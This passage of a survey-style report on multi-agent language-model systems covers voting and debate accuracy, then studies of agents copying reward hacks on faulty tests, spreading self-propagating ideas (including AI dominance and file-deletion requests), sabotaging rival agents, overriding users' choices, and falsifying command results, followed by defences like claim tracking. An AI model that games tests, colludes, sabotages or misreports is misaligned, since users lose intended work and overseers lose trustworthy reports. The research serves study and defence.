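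$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of voters, and $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0.44 in the example. The result stays below $1/\bar\varphi$ no matter how many voters there are.

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or has no bearing on another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the roughly 94% that would be expected from independent voters with the same error rates. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions. Some of these errors may be defensible, though, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the questions came from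 those on which people disagreed most.

Mixing models helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges of product data. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best model's 90.5%, though people usually can't tell which model is best until they have seen the answers. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

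### What debate adds

In a debate, agents first answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and reasoning and revise their own, often for two or three rounds. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better with debate than with a single agent at arithmetic, factual questions and writing biographies. Later studies tested whether the gain came from the discussion or just from generating more answers. With the same computing budget, debate often did no better than a simple vote. In 2025, Choi and colleagues argued that voting accounts for most of the reported gains and that debate by itself doesn't raise the expected number of correct answers.

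Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 open models, most of them small. Three agents debated for three rounds, which produces nine answers, and the alternative was a vote over nine separate answers from the same model. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
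| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beats a single answer, as Du and colleagues reported, but the vote does as well or better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because the agents kept rereading each other's text. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates in their own early runs had silently overflowed the models' context windows. Fixing this turned debate's 1.8-point deficit into a tie, so we should be careful with older results against debate.

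On average, discussion doesn't improve accuracy, because it leads agents to abandon correct answers as well as wrong ones. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents answered 4,900 questions and then either reconsidered alone or read the others' full reasoning. The majority was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate made the majority answer right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens. On some tasks, debate lowered accuracy. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports 60.7% accuracy on hard knowledge questions for debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 66.7% for copies that corrected their own work alone.

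Batra and colleagues studied how debate affects agreement. With two of the three models, three agents that debated for three rounds were about one percentage point more accurate than a vote over their first answers. The gain with the third model was too small to be sure of. The debaters had also done more work, since the vote used only the first round. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that had spent the same rounds thinking alone. After twelve rounds, the three debaters amounted to 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for those working alone. Agents that correct each other's mistakes also end up agreeing, so a low number of effective votes isn't necessarily bad. The extra unanimous errors are the main problem, because people tend to take unanimity as a sign that an answer is safe.

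The agents' written arguments don't help much in spotting this. Batra and colleagues stopped agents just after they had read the others' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning of their own. Of the agents that later changed their answer, about half to two thirds already gave the new one, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% when agents were thinking alone. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a switch that has already happened.

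Still, debate can overturn a wrong majority, which a vote on the same first answers can't do. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, teams of different models corrected 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, and teams of copies of one model corrected 42.9%. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange, so long debates are hard to justify. Even so, a vote over nine answers from the same mix of models was about one point more accurate than the mixed debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate helped most when the first answers were wrong in different ways. Limiting what agents read may also help. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a debate that passed on only a varied selection of messages scored higher than a majority vote in eight of twelve comparisons and lower in four.

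None of these debate experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and nearly all of them gave every agent the same question and information. Agents with the same information have little to tell each other that they couldn't have worked out alone, so three copies that have read the same page about electric buses can simply vote. But in a hidden profile, a vote without discussion is almost bound to fail, so two subagents that have read different pages should compare what they found.

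## How rule-breaking, harmful ideas and conflict spread between agents

An agent often can't tell that a claim it repeats is false, but it can usually tell when it is breaking a rule, because the rule is in its instructions. When one of the bus report's subagents notes in the shared record that a found password opens a paid database, the other can see both the council's ban and that the password worked. To study whether an agent follows the rule or the other agent's example, researchers have mostly used programming tasks, where cheating is easy to detect.

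### Cheating on a faulty test

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or to write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write ABORT and explain why if a task was impossible. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it. Agents cheated if they wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. This is *reward hacking*, passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

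Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

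Seeing a teammate cheat doesn't explain the whole jump from 7% to 94%. The teams' instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced that first-round cheating to this one sentence. The agents that saw a cheat weren't a random sample either, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably makes its teammates more likely to cheat too.

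A later experiment avoided both difficulties by planting cheats in the record and varying only their number:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat had a large effect on all three models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

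### Permission and method

A teammate's accepted cheat could influence an agent in two ways. The label may suggest that cheating is permitted, or the code may show the agent how to do it. Vaid tried to separate these explanations by showing agents the same cheat and changing what the record and the instructions said about acceptance. These results for gpt-5.6-luna come from three of the experiments:

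| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Only the sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, without the sentence or labels | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat with labels | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| The cheat with the sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| The cheat with both | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Permission matters, because the sentence about acceptance led many agents to cheat even with no example to copy. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The example matters too, since most agents copied it when there was no sign of approval, and even when it was automatically labelled "rejected". Every correct program failed the faulty test, so the teammate's cheat was also the only example of code that passed.

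In the third row, agents saw how to cheat but also learned that a teammate had broken the rule, which may weaken the rule by itself, so the result can't show that they only copied a method. When single agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, cheating rose only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling them the code came from an accepted teammate made no difference, so the source of the code can't explain the whole gap between this result and the third row. The wording of the cheat may also have mattered, because agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the researcher.

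In their written reasoning, agents often said they copied because of the acceptance. Vaid puts more weight on the label experiments, since written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behavior.

Vaid also replaced the automatic label with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record. Of the agents that then saw a cheat there, 34% cheated themselves. The experiment had no control group of agents that hadn't seen a cheat, so we don't know how many would have cheated anyway.

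### Warnings, later tasks and large networks

A warning from an honest teammate greatly reduced cheating if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. When the record contained one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. When the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning without the label. A message in which the cheater recommended its own approach had no effect.

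Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were also more likely to cheat on a second problem, whose record was empty. Within one conversation, 70% of them cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started the first with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing the agent therefore removed most of the effect, which seems to stay mainly in the conversation history.

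To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

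However, these results come from one programming problem. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in Vaid's networks followed the rule despite the planted cheater. Some of the cheating on the first problem may have had another cause, because agents sometimes cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty, so seeing teammates fail can evidently lead agents to cheat even without an example to copy.

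Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. About 80% of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna, so the results are much stronger evidence about that model than about the others.

### A study that ranked the models differently

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that two of Anthropic's models cheated more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after seeing programs by models that cheat. Vaid's results might suggest nearly the opposite, that Anthropic's models resist copying and OpenAI's don't. Hu's team trained two small models until they cheated regularly, then showed other agents 3, 5 or 10 of these models' passing programs from different tasks. With programs from the small model that spread cheating more, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85%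 of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%.

The two studies tested for copying in different models, so a difference between model versions could explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues also counted only three ways of tampering with the testing software. Their count leaves out writing the expected answer into the program, which made up most of the cheating in Vaid's study. Hu's tasks also had correct solutions that could pass, so a model that programmed well had less reason to cheat.

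GPT-5.5's low cheating rate rose after a small change in the procedure. When its first attempt failed and it could try again after seeing the test results, it cheated in roughly 15% to 30% of cases with two of the three sources. Tests of only an agent's first answer could miss this.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as agents learn from each other's passing programs. Let $x_t$ be the share of cheats among the passing programs at step $t$. While cheats are rare,

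$$x_{t+1} \approx \mathcal{R}\,x_t, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

If a small share $x_t$ of programs are cheats, an agent that reads $k$ programs sees a cheat with probability of about $k\,x_t$. If it sees one cheat, it copies it with probability $\theta_1$. If it sees none, it solves the task with probability $u_0$. The share of cheats grows when $\mathcal{R} = k\theta_1/u_0$ is above 1. With $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, an agent that solves 80% of its tasks has $\mathcal{R} = 0.5/0.8 = 0.63$, and one that solves 30% has $\mathcal{R} = 0.5/0.3 = 1.67$. Both agents are equally likely to copy a cheat they see, but the stronger one writes enough honest programs that the share of cheats shrinks.

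The results broadly support this. On the full set of tasks, cheats generally became rarer from one agent to the next as honest programs diluted them. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of cheat became more common. Gemini's code also contained more comments justifying the cheat, and these comments became more persuasive with each copy.

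An agent that doesn't copy a teammate's cheating may still cheat when it follows a cheating model's plan. Llama 3.3 70B almost never copied a teammate's cheat, but it cheated on 16% to 41% of problems when one of the cheating models wrote its plan. A plan spells out the steps, so Llama may have failed to copy cheats from teammates' code because it lacked the skill. Claude Opus 5 cheated on at most 3% of problems under the same planner.

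A cheating agent can also gain influence without other agents copying it. Hu and colleagues had orchestrators choose among four programmer agents based on their earlier work and test results. Several orchestrators gave more tasks to the cheating programmer than to an honest version of the same model. If agents share their work, giving the cheater more tasks also exposes the others to more cheats.

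### Rules outside programming

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models recommend a toner cartridge supplier to a company. The prompt described an environmental regulation on large purchases. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. Depending on the model, agents chose a certified supplier in 43.5% to 89.5% of cases.

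Several kinds of pressure could lead to large compliance failures, including pressure from managers or employees and news about another agent, such as a fine or an escape from an audit. Agents already know how to pick a cheaper supplier, so their peers can't have influenced them by teaching them a method. The permission explanation fits the result better, though agents may also have used the news to estimate their own chance of a fine.

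Agents also seem more willing to continue harmful work than to start it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), harmful actions occurred in 0% to 5% of normal tasks but in 40% to 95% of tasks that began with another agent's unsafe work. This doesn't show that such behaviour would keep spreading by itself.

### Ideas that agents pass on

In these studies, agents copied behaviour because it seemed useful for their own tasks. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that, once adopted, lead an agent to pass them on. The researchers had a language model write messages and repeatedly revise the ones that spread best.

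The first experiment used groups of six agents with programming tasks. One agent started out with the idea and could send messages to the rest. Another agent counted as a convert only if the memory file it kept clearly advocated the idea at the end.

Benign ideas, such as concern for whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some of the agents that adopted it abandoned their tasks, though seriously harmful actions were rare. Much of the spread came from the first agent writing to everyone, and far fewer agents adopted the idea when the first agent could reach only one other.

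An idea would have to survive many handovers to spread through a large network. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this by having agents meet in pairs and then erasing their conversation history, leaving only their files. In many of these chains, the original belief faded as agents reworded it and merged it with their existing instructions, but they kept passing on what was left. A high transmission rate therefore doesn't mean that the original belief survives.

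Messages that asked for a specific action, from creating a harmless text file to deleting a user's files, were more stable. Agents that stored the message in a file their harness loaded into every new session passed it on in 55% of meetings. Those that stored it in another file passed it on in only 17%. If an agent passes the message on with probability $p$ in each meeting, the number of agents carrying the message grows when each one meets more than $1/p$ new agents. Two meetings are therefore enough at 55%, and six at 17%.

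Resistance depended on the model and the kind of message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the requests for action even when the researchers put them in its own instructions, and it warned the other agent instead. GPT-5.4 rejected the idea of AI dominance but was about as susceptible to the requests for action as Haiku 4.5 was. We therefore can't infer from a model's general ability, or from one test, that it will resist the next message.

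In these experiments, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would get past the warning. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the other agent to remove the message from its files. Agents with a task to do were less likely to pass a message on, mostly because the task distracted them.

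The warning worked much better here than in Vaid's study. A likely reason is that these agents had it in their instructions from the start, whereas Vaid's agents got it from a teammate after the system had already approved the cheat.

### What competitive games do to agents

Agents may also change through interaction when nobody is trying to persuade them. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had language models play over 3,500 three-player games. In each of five rounds, the players talked and then chose whether to cooperate with or betray each of the others. Before and after each game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people for one's own ends).

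In some games all three players had the same neutral prompt. In others, one player had that prompt, one had instructions to value honesty and cooperation, and one had instructions to win by any means. The table gives the average change in the neutral player's score, in percentage points:

| Model | Agreeableness, all neutral | Agreeableness, mixed players | Machiavellianism, all neutral | Machiavellianism, mixed players |
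|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial on these measures, with larger changes in the mixed games. Qwen moved slightly the other way and gpt-oss hardly changed. The changes in the all-neutral games can't come from a malicious player, so part of what Chang and colleagues call "misalignment contagion" is an effect of the game itself. The difference between the two kinds of game is better evidence of influence from other players, but that difference is large for only two of the four models.

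A questionnaire is also a limited way to measure this. The agents answered right after a game in which others may have betrayed them, with the whole game still in their history. The experiment didn't test whether they would treat anyone worse in a later task.

Repeating the system prompt during the game often made the drift worse. Chang and colleagues conclude that a system prompt captures too little of a model's usual character. But the prompt told the agent that it was "a competitive game player", so repeating it may have made the agent more competitive.

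Adding statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as ones about treating people kindly, worked better and often removed the drift. However, the statements came from the same collection as the questions, so agents may have scored better partly because they had just read similar sentences.

### Three agents with contradictory instructions

Agents can harm each other without a bad example, a harmful idea or a competitive game. Anthropic showed this by giving three copies of the same model ordinary programming tasks that could not all be completed. Each copy had to convert the same Python program on a shared machine into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

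An agent in this position installs its version of the program and later finds it replaced. This can happen simply because another agent has different instructions, but agents using any of the tested models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own versions and sabotage the competing ones. The other agents took this as proof of hostility and responded more aggressively.

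The conflict could end by force, when one agent shut the others out, by passivity, when all but one gave up, or in a truce that every agent accepted. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, which Anthropic says was because those models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

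Agents that reached a truce usually did so after recognising that the others were following conflicting instructions. In many cases they apologised, cleaned up what they had done and asked a human to decide.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace, and their greater capability let them do this quickly. An operator who looks only at the final state would miss the period when one agent had taken control.

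Agents may also end a conflict in a way their users don't want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their own users' instructions. The conflict ended peacefully, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

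A careless orchestrator could cause the same problem. If it tells two subagents to write the final version of the bus report in the same file, one with a recommendation and one without, they will keep undoing each other's work.

### From the laboratory to deployed systems

These experiments are good evidence that agents can influence each other's behavior, but the percentages they report are poor estimates of what would happen in ordinary use. Vaid used tasks with tests that agents could not pass honestly, Hu and colleagues started with agents they had trained to cheat, and Papadopoulos and colleagues selected the messages that spread best. In a working company, most tasks have an honest solution, and agents with different jobs and histories will probably react less similarly.

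The best field evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts there to start self-spreading ideas, but no sign that any had been very successful. They built a local copy of the site, where their method for developing messages failed too. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea. A moderately successful version needed help from conventional malicious software.

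Studies differ on whether agents on Moltbook enforce norms on each other. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that posts with risky instructions were more likely than other posts to get replies that enforced a norm. *Form Without Function* (2026) found no evidence of agents enforcing community norms and reports that they almost never voted posts down. Both could be right if some agents object in replies but nothing happens to the post. The first study had no logs of what agents did after reading the risky posts, so it can't show whether the objections stopped any agents from following the instructions.

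Incidents with deployed models or in realistic tests show that peer influence also occurs outside small experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cited their peers when they continued the break-in at Hugging Face, although those agents may have been inclined to cheat already. Anderson also cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. But incidents come to light because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents see a peer break a rule and don't follow.

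Even if few agents cheat without an earlier example, a large group is likely to include at least one that does. In one of Vaid's experiments, only 2 of 314 agents, about 0.6%, cheated when the shared record was empty. If each agent independently has that chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in 10% of teams of 16 and in 80% of groups of 256. Every agent that reads the shared record can then see the example.

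## Finding where an error began and stopping it

Suppose a reader notices that the bus report budgets half the real price for chargers. Correcting the total takes a minute. But the wrong price may also be in the costs subagent's notes, in the shared record and in the comparison with diesel, and the next report may go wrong in the same way. A thorough repair takes five steps:

1. Keep a record of what each agent received, from whom, and what it did next.
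2. Find the first step that went wrong.
3. Correct that step and rerun everything that depended on it.
4. Add a check where such errors enter the system, or where one agent passes them on to many.
5. Put faults into the repaired system on purpose and see whether it copes.

### What to record

An operator who has only the agents' messages can't tell whether a subagent misread a web page or the page was wrong, so the record of a run needs to include each step's input as well as its output. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides TraceElephant, a benchmark of failed runs recorded this way. The harness should write the record and store it where agents can't change it, since some of OpenAI's July agents falsified the results of their own commands.

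The layout of a log can also affect how well a model finds the first wrong step. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave models the same failed runs as raw logs and as logs with each agent's consecutive steps grouped together. The grouping added no information, but it raised the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 found the first wrong step from 20.6% to 48.4%. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, improved only from 46.4% to 48.8%.

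### Finding the first wrong step

A failed run often contains several mistakes, and some of them do no harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the run as it would have gone if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

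In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared the lists and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, although the retrieved table had it in tenth place. This was the decisive error, but the wrong answer, five instead of six, only appeared at step 19.

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o identified the right agent 53.5% of the time when given the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when given the log one step at a time. Choosing a step at random would have been right about 12% of the time.

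The best results of 2026 are much better, but they depend heavily on the kind of failure:

| Study | Failures | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When, average | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically designed systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, one hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
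| Deng and colleagues | Injected errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Both 2026 methods map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follow the map back from the visible symptom. Bakish's method identifies the exact step about 47% of the time when its two rows are pooled, so Deng's method does better on the full dataset, although it also used a different model. Errors in the hand-built system are harder to trace partly because its logs run to as many as 130 steps, while the other logs have at most ten.

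Better models account for much of the progress since 2025. When reading whole logs from the automatically designed systems, GPT-4o found the step where the error began about 13% of the time, and Opus 5 found it 46.4% of the time. Bakish's full method raised this to 55.2%, or 11 more of the 125 logs.

The last row of the table uses Who&When Pro, a larger dataset whose makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives reliable labels but may also make the errors easier to find. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a locator that uses no language model. It learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments tend to mark the decisive step. It found 90.9% of the inserted errors but only 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant.

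Part of that drop occurred because the locator had about 27 steps per run to choose from in TraceElephant, compared with only six in Who&When Pro, and far fewer examples to learn from. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found surface cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal an error. In another benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 only because its better results on injected errors offset its worse results on natural ones. A tool's score on injected errors is therefore a poor guide to its performance on real failures.

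For now, these tools are most useful for narrowing the search. Deng's method came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of the Who&When failures, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a method that returns a range of steps instead of one. Totals over many failures are also more reliable than results for single failures. In the hand-built system, all three of Zhang's methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, though they were usually wrong about the step.

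### Repairing the step and rerunning what depended on it

The definition of a decisive error also suggests a way to test a suspected step. The operator restores the state just before the step, corrects the step, and lets the agents continue. Because agents vary from run to run, this takes several runs with the correction and some without it. If nine out of ten corrected runs succeed and only two out of ten uncorrected ones do, the step was probably the decisive error. A corrected run that fails doesn't rule the step out, because a second, independent mistake may have caused the failure.

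Next, the operator has to correct everything built on the error. In the bus report, the charger price affects the budget, the comparison with diesel and the recommendation, but not the summary of other towns' experience. So the operator redoes the first three and deletes the wrong price from every note and history that an agent will read again. Labelling the price as wrong may not be enough, since in Vaid's experiments some agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

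In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, detecting false claims barely helped when the claims weren't also blocked. They planted false claims in groups of agents and tested a defence that detects such claims, blocks them and sends them back for correction. With detection on but blocking off, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. This version also used more tokens than any other in the test.

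If the same agent keeps causing trouble, its prompt may need repair. The agent with the worst output isn't always the one to fix, because it may have received bad input. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract the inherited part:

$$r_v = \max\Bigl(0,\ \Delta h_v - \sum_u w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\Bigr)$$

$\Delta h_v$ is how much worse agent $v$ does its job than in a healthy run, and $w_{vu}$ is the share of agent $u$'s decline that normally carries over to $v$. Suppose the orchestrator's work has declined by 0.6 and the costs subagent's by 0.5, with $w = 0.9$. The orchestrator's own share is $0.6 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. Most of its decline came from the subagent, so the subagent needs repair.

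When the researchers disabled one agent's function, this method identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. In a second test, they could restore one agent's original prompt, and doing so raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of a healthy group. This repair was easy because the researchers had the correct prompt and a healthy run for comparison, both of which an operator lacks if the system never worked well.

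Imperfect diagnoses can still help with later tasks. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual process.

### What a check can achieve

Take again a report with $n$ parts, each of which fails with probability $p$. If a verifier catches and repairs a share $d$ of the errors, the report fails with probability

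$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If each of $n = 10$ parts has an error probability of $p = 0.02$, a verifier that catches a fraction $d = 0.8$ of errors reduces the failure rate from 18.3% to 3.9%. With 50 parts and the same verifier, it rises to 18.2%, so a longer job needs a better verifier to keep the same failure rate.

A single check of the finished report would leave almost the same failure rate, 3.7%, if it also caught 80% of the bad reports. But errors are usually harder to spot in a long report than in one part, and other agents may have built on them by the time the report is finished. Checking the charger price before the orchestrator uses it takes less work than finding the error later.

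The formula assumes that every error is equally visible to the verifier. A verifier that runs on the same model as the workers may share their blind spots. Suppose it can never see half of their errors and catches 80% of the rest. It then catches only 40% overall, and adding more copies of it hardly helps:

| Verifiers | Report fails if there are no shared blind spots | Report fails if half the errors are invisible |
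|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| One | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Two | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| Any number | Close to 0% | At least 9.6% |

The value of $d$ is also hard to measure. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) reports that adding an agent that inspects messages and a way for agents to challenge each other recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made. That is the best case, and the researchers introduced the errors themselves. The same verifier may catch far fewer of the errors that agents make naturally.

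False alarms can also introduce errors and interrupt the work. Suppose the verifier wrongly flags 10% of the correct parts. An average report has 9.8 correct parts and 0.2 wrong ones, so it produces 0.98 false alarms and 0.16 true ones. About six out of seven alarms are therefore false. If the workers respond to one false alarm in ten by replacing a correct result with a wrong one, the report's failure rate rises from 3.9% to 13.0%. If every alarm stops the work until a person checks it, work on about 70% of reports will stop at least once.

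### Tracking claims

Xie and colleagues built a defence that checks claims as they pass between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from the confirmed ones, it goes through. If it contradicts them, the sender gets it back with the evidence and has to rewrite the message. The defence treats all other claims as uncertain, and the operator decides how many of these to look up.

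The researchers attacked three frameworks with false claims, some of which posed as company policy or as urgent security fixes. These are the averages:

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| A filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| A control on who may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
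| Claim tracking, uncertain claims only labelled | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim tracking, lookups at hubs | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Claim tracking, lookups everywhere | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

The message filter and the control on who may act next kept out most false claims but rarely left a usable result, so a defence's blocking rate can be very misleading by itself. Claim tracking can remove one sentence and let the rest of the message through. Looking up claims only at hubs, such as an orchestrator that writes to every other agent, worked nearly as well as looking them up everywhere and used about half the tokens.

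Some results were weaker than the averages. On LangGraph, the lightest version of claim tracking blocked only 58.3% of the claims falsely presented as company policy. The lookups also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a council comparing bus prices has no equivalent. In addition, once claim tracking confirms a false claim, that claim becomes part of the standard for judging later ones.

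### Giving one agent better evidence

Agents also make fewer mistakes if they have the facts they need. Yu and colleagues used the original question to search for relevant documents and gave these to the one agent that their method, REPA, had singled out. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and token use by 16% compared with providing no documents. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to one. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B were about equally accurate either way, but Qwen2.5-14B was less accurate when only one agent had the documents.

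This experiment used questions without injected errors, so it shows that evidence helps, but not whether it stops an error that is already spreading. The experiment also did not test giving the documents to a randomly chosen agent. Some of the 19 points might therefore be achievable without REPA, for instance by giving the documents to whichever agent writes the answer.

### Voting on very small steps

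Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had GPT-4.1 mini solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent made a single move, and for every move the system asked new agents until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of all others. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, all $s$ steps come out right with probability

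$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

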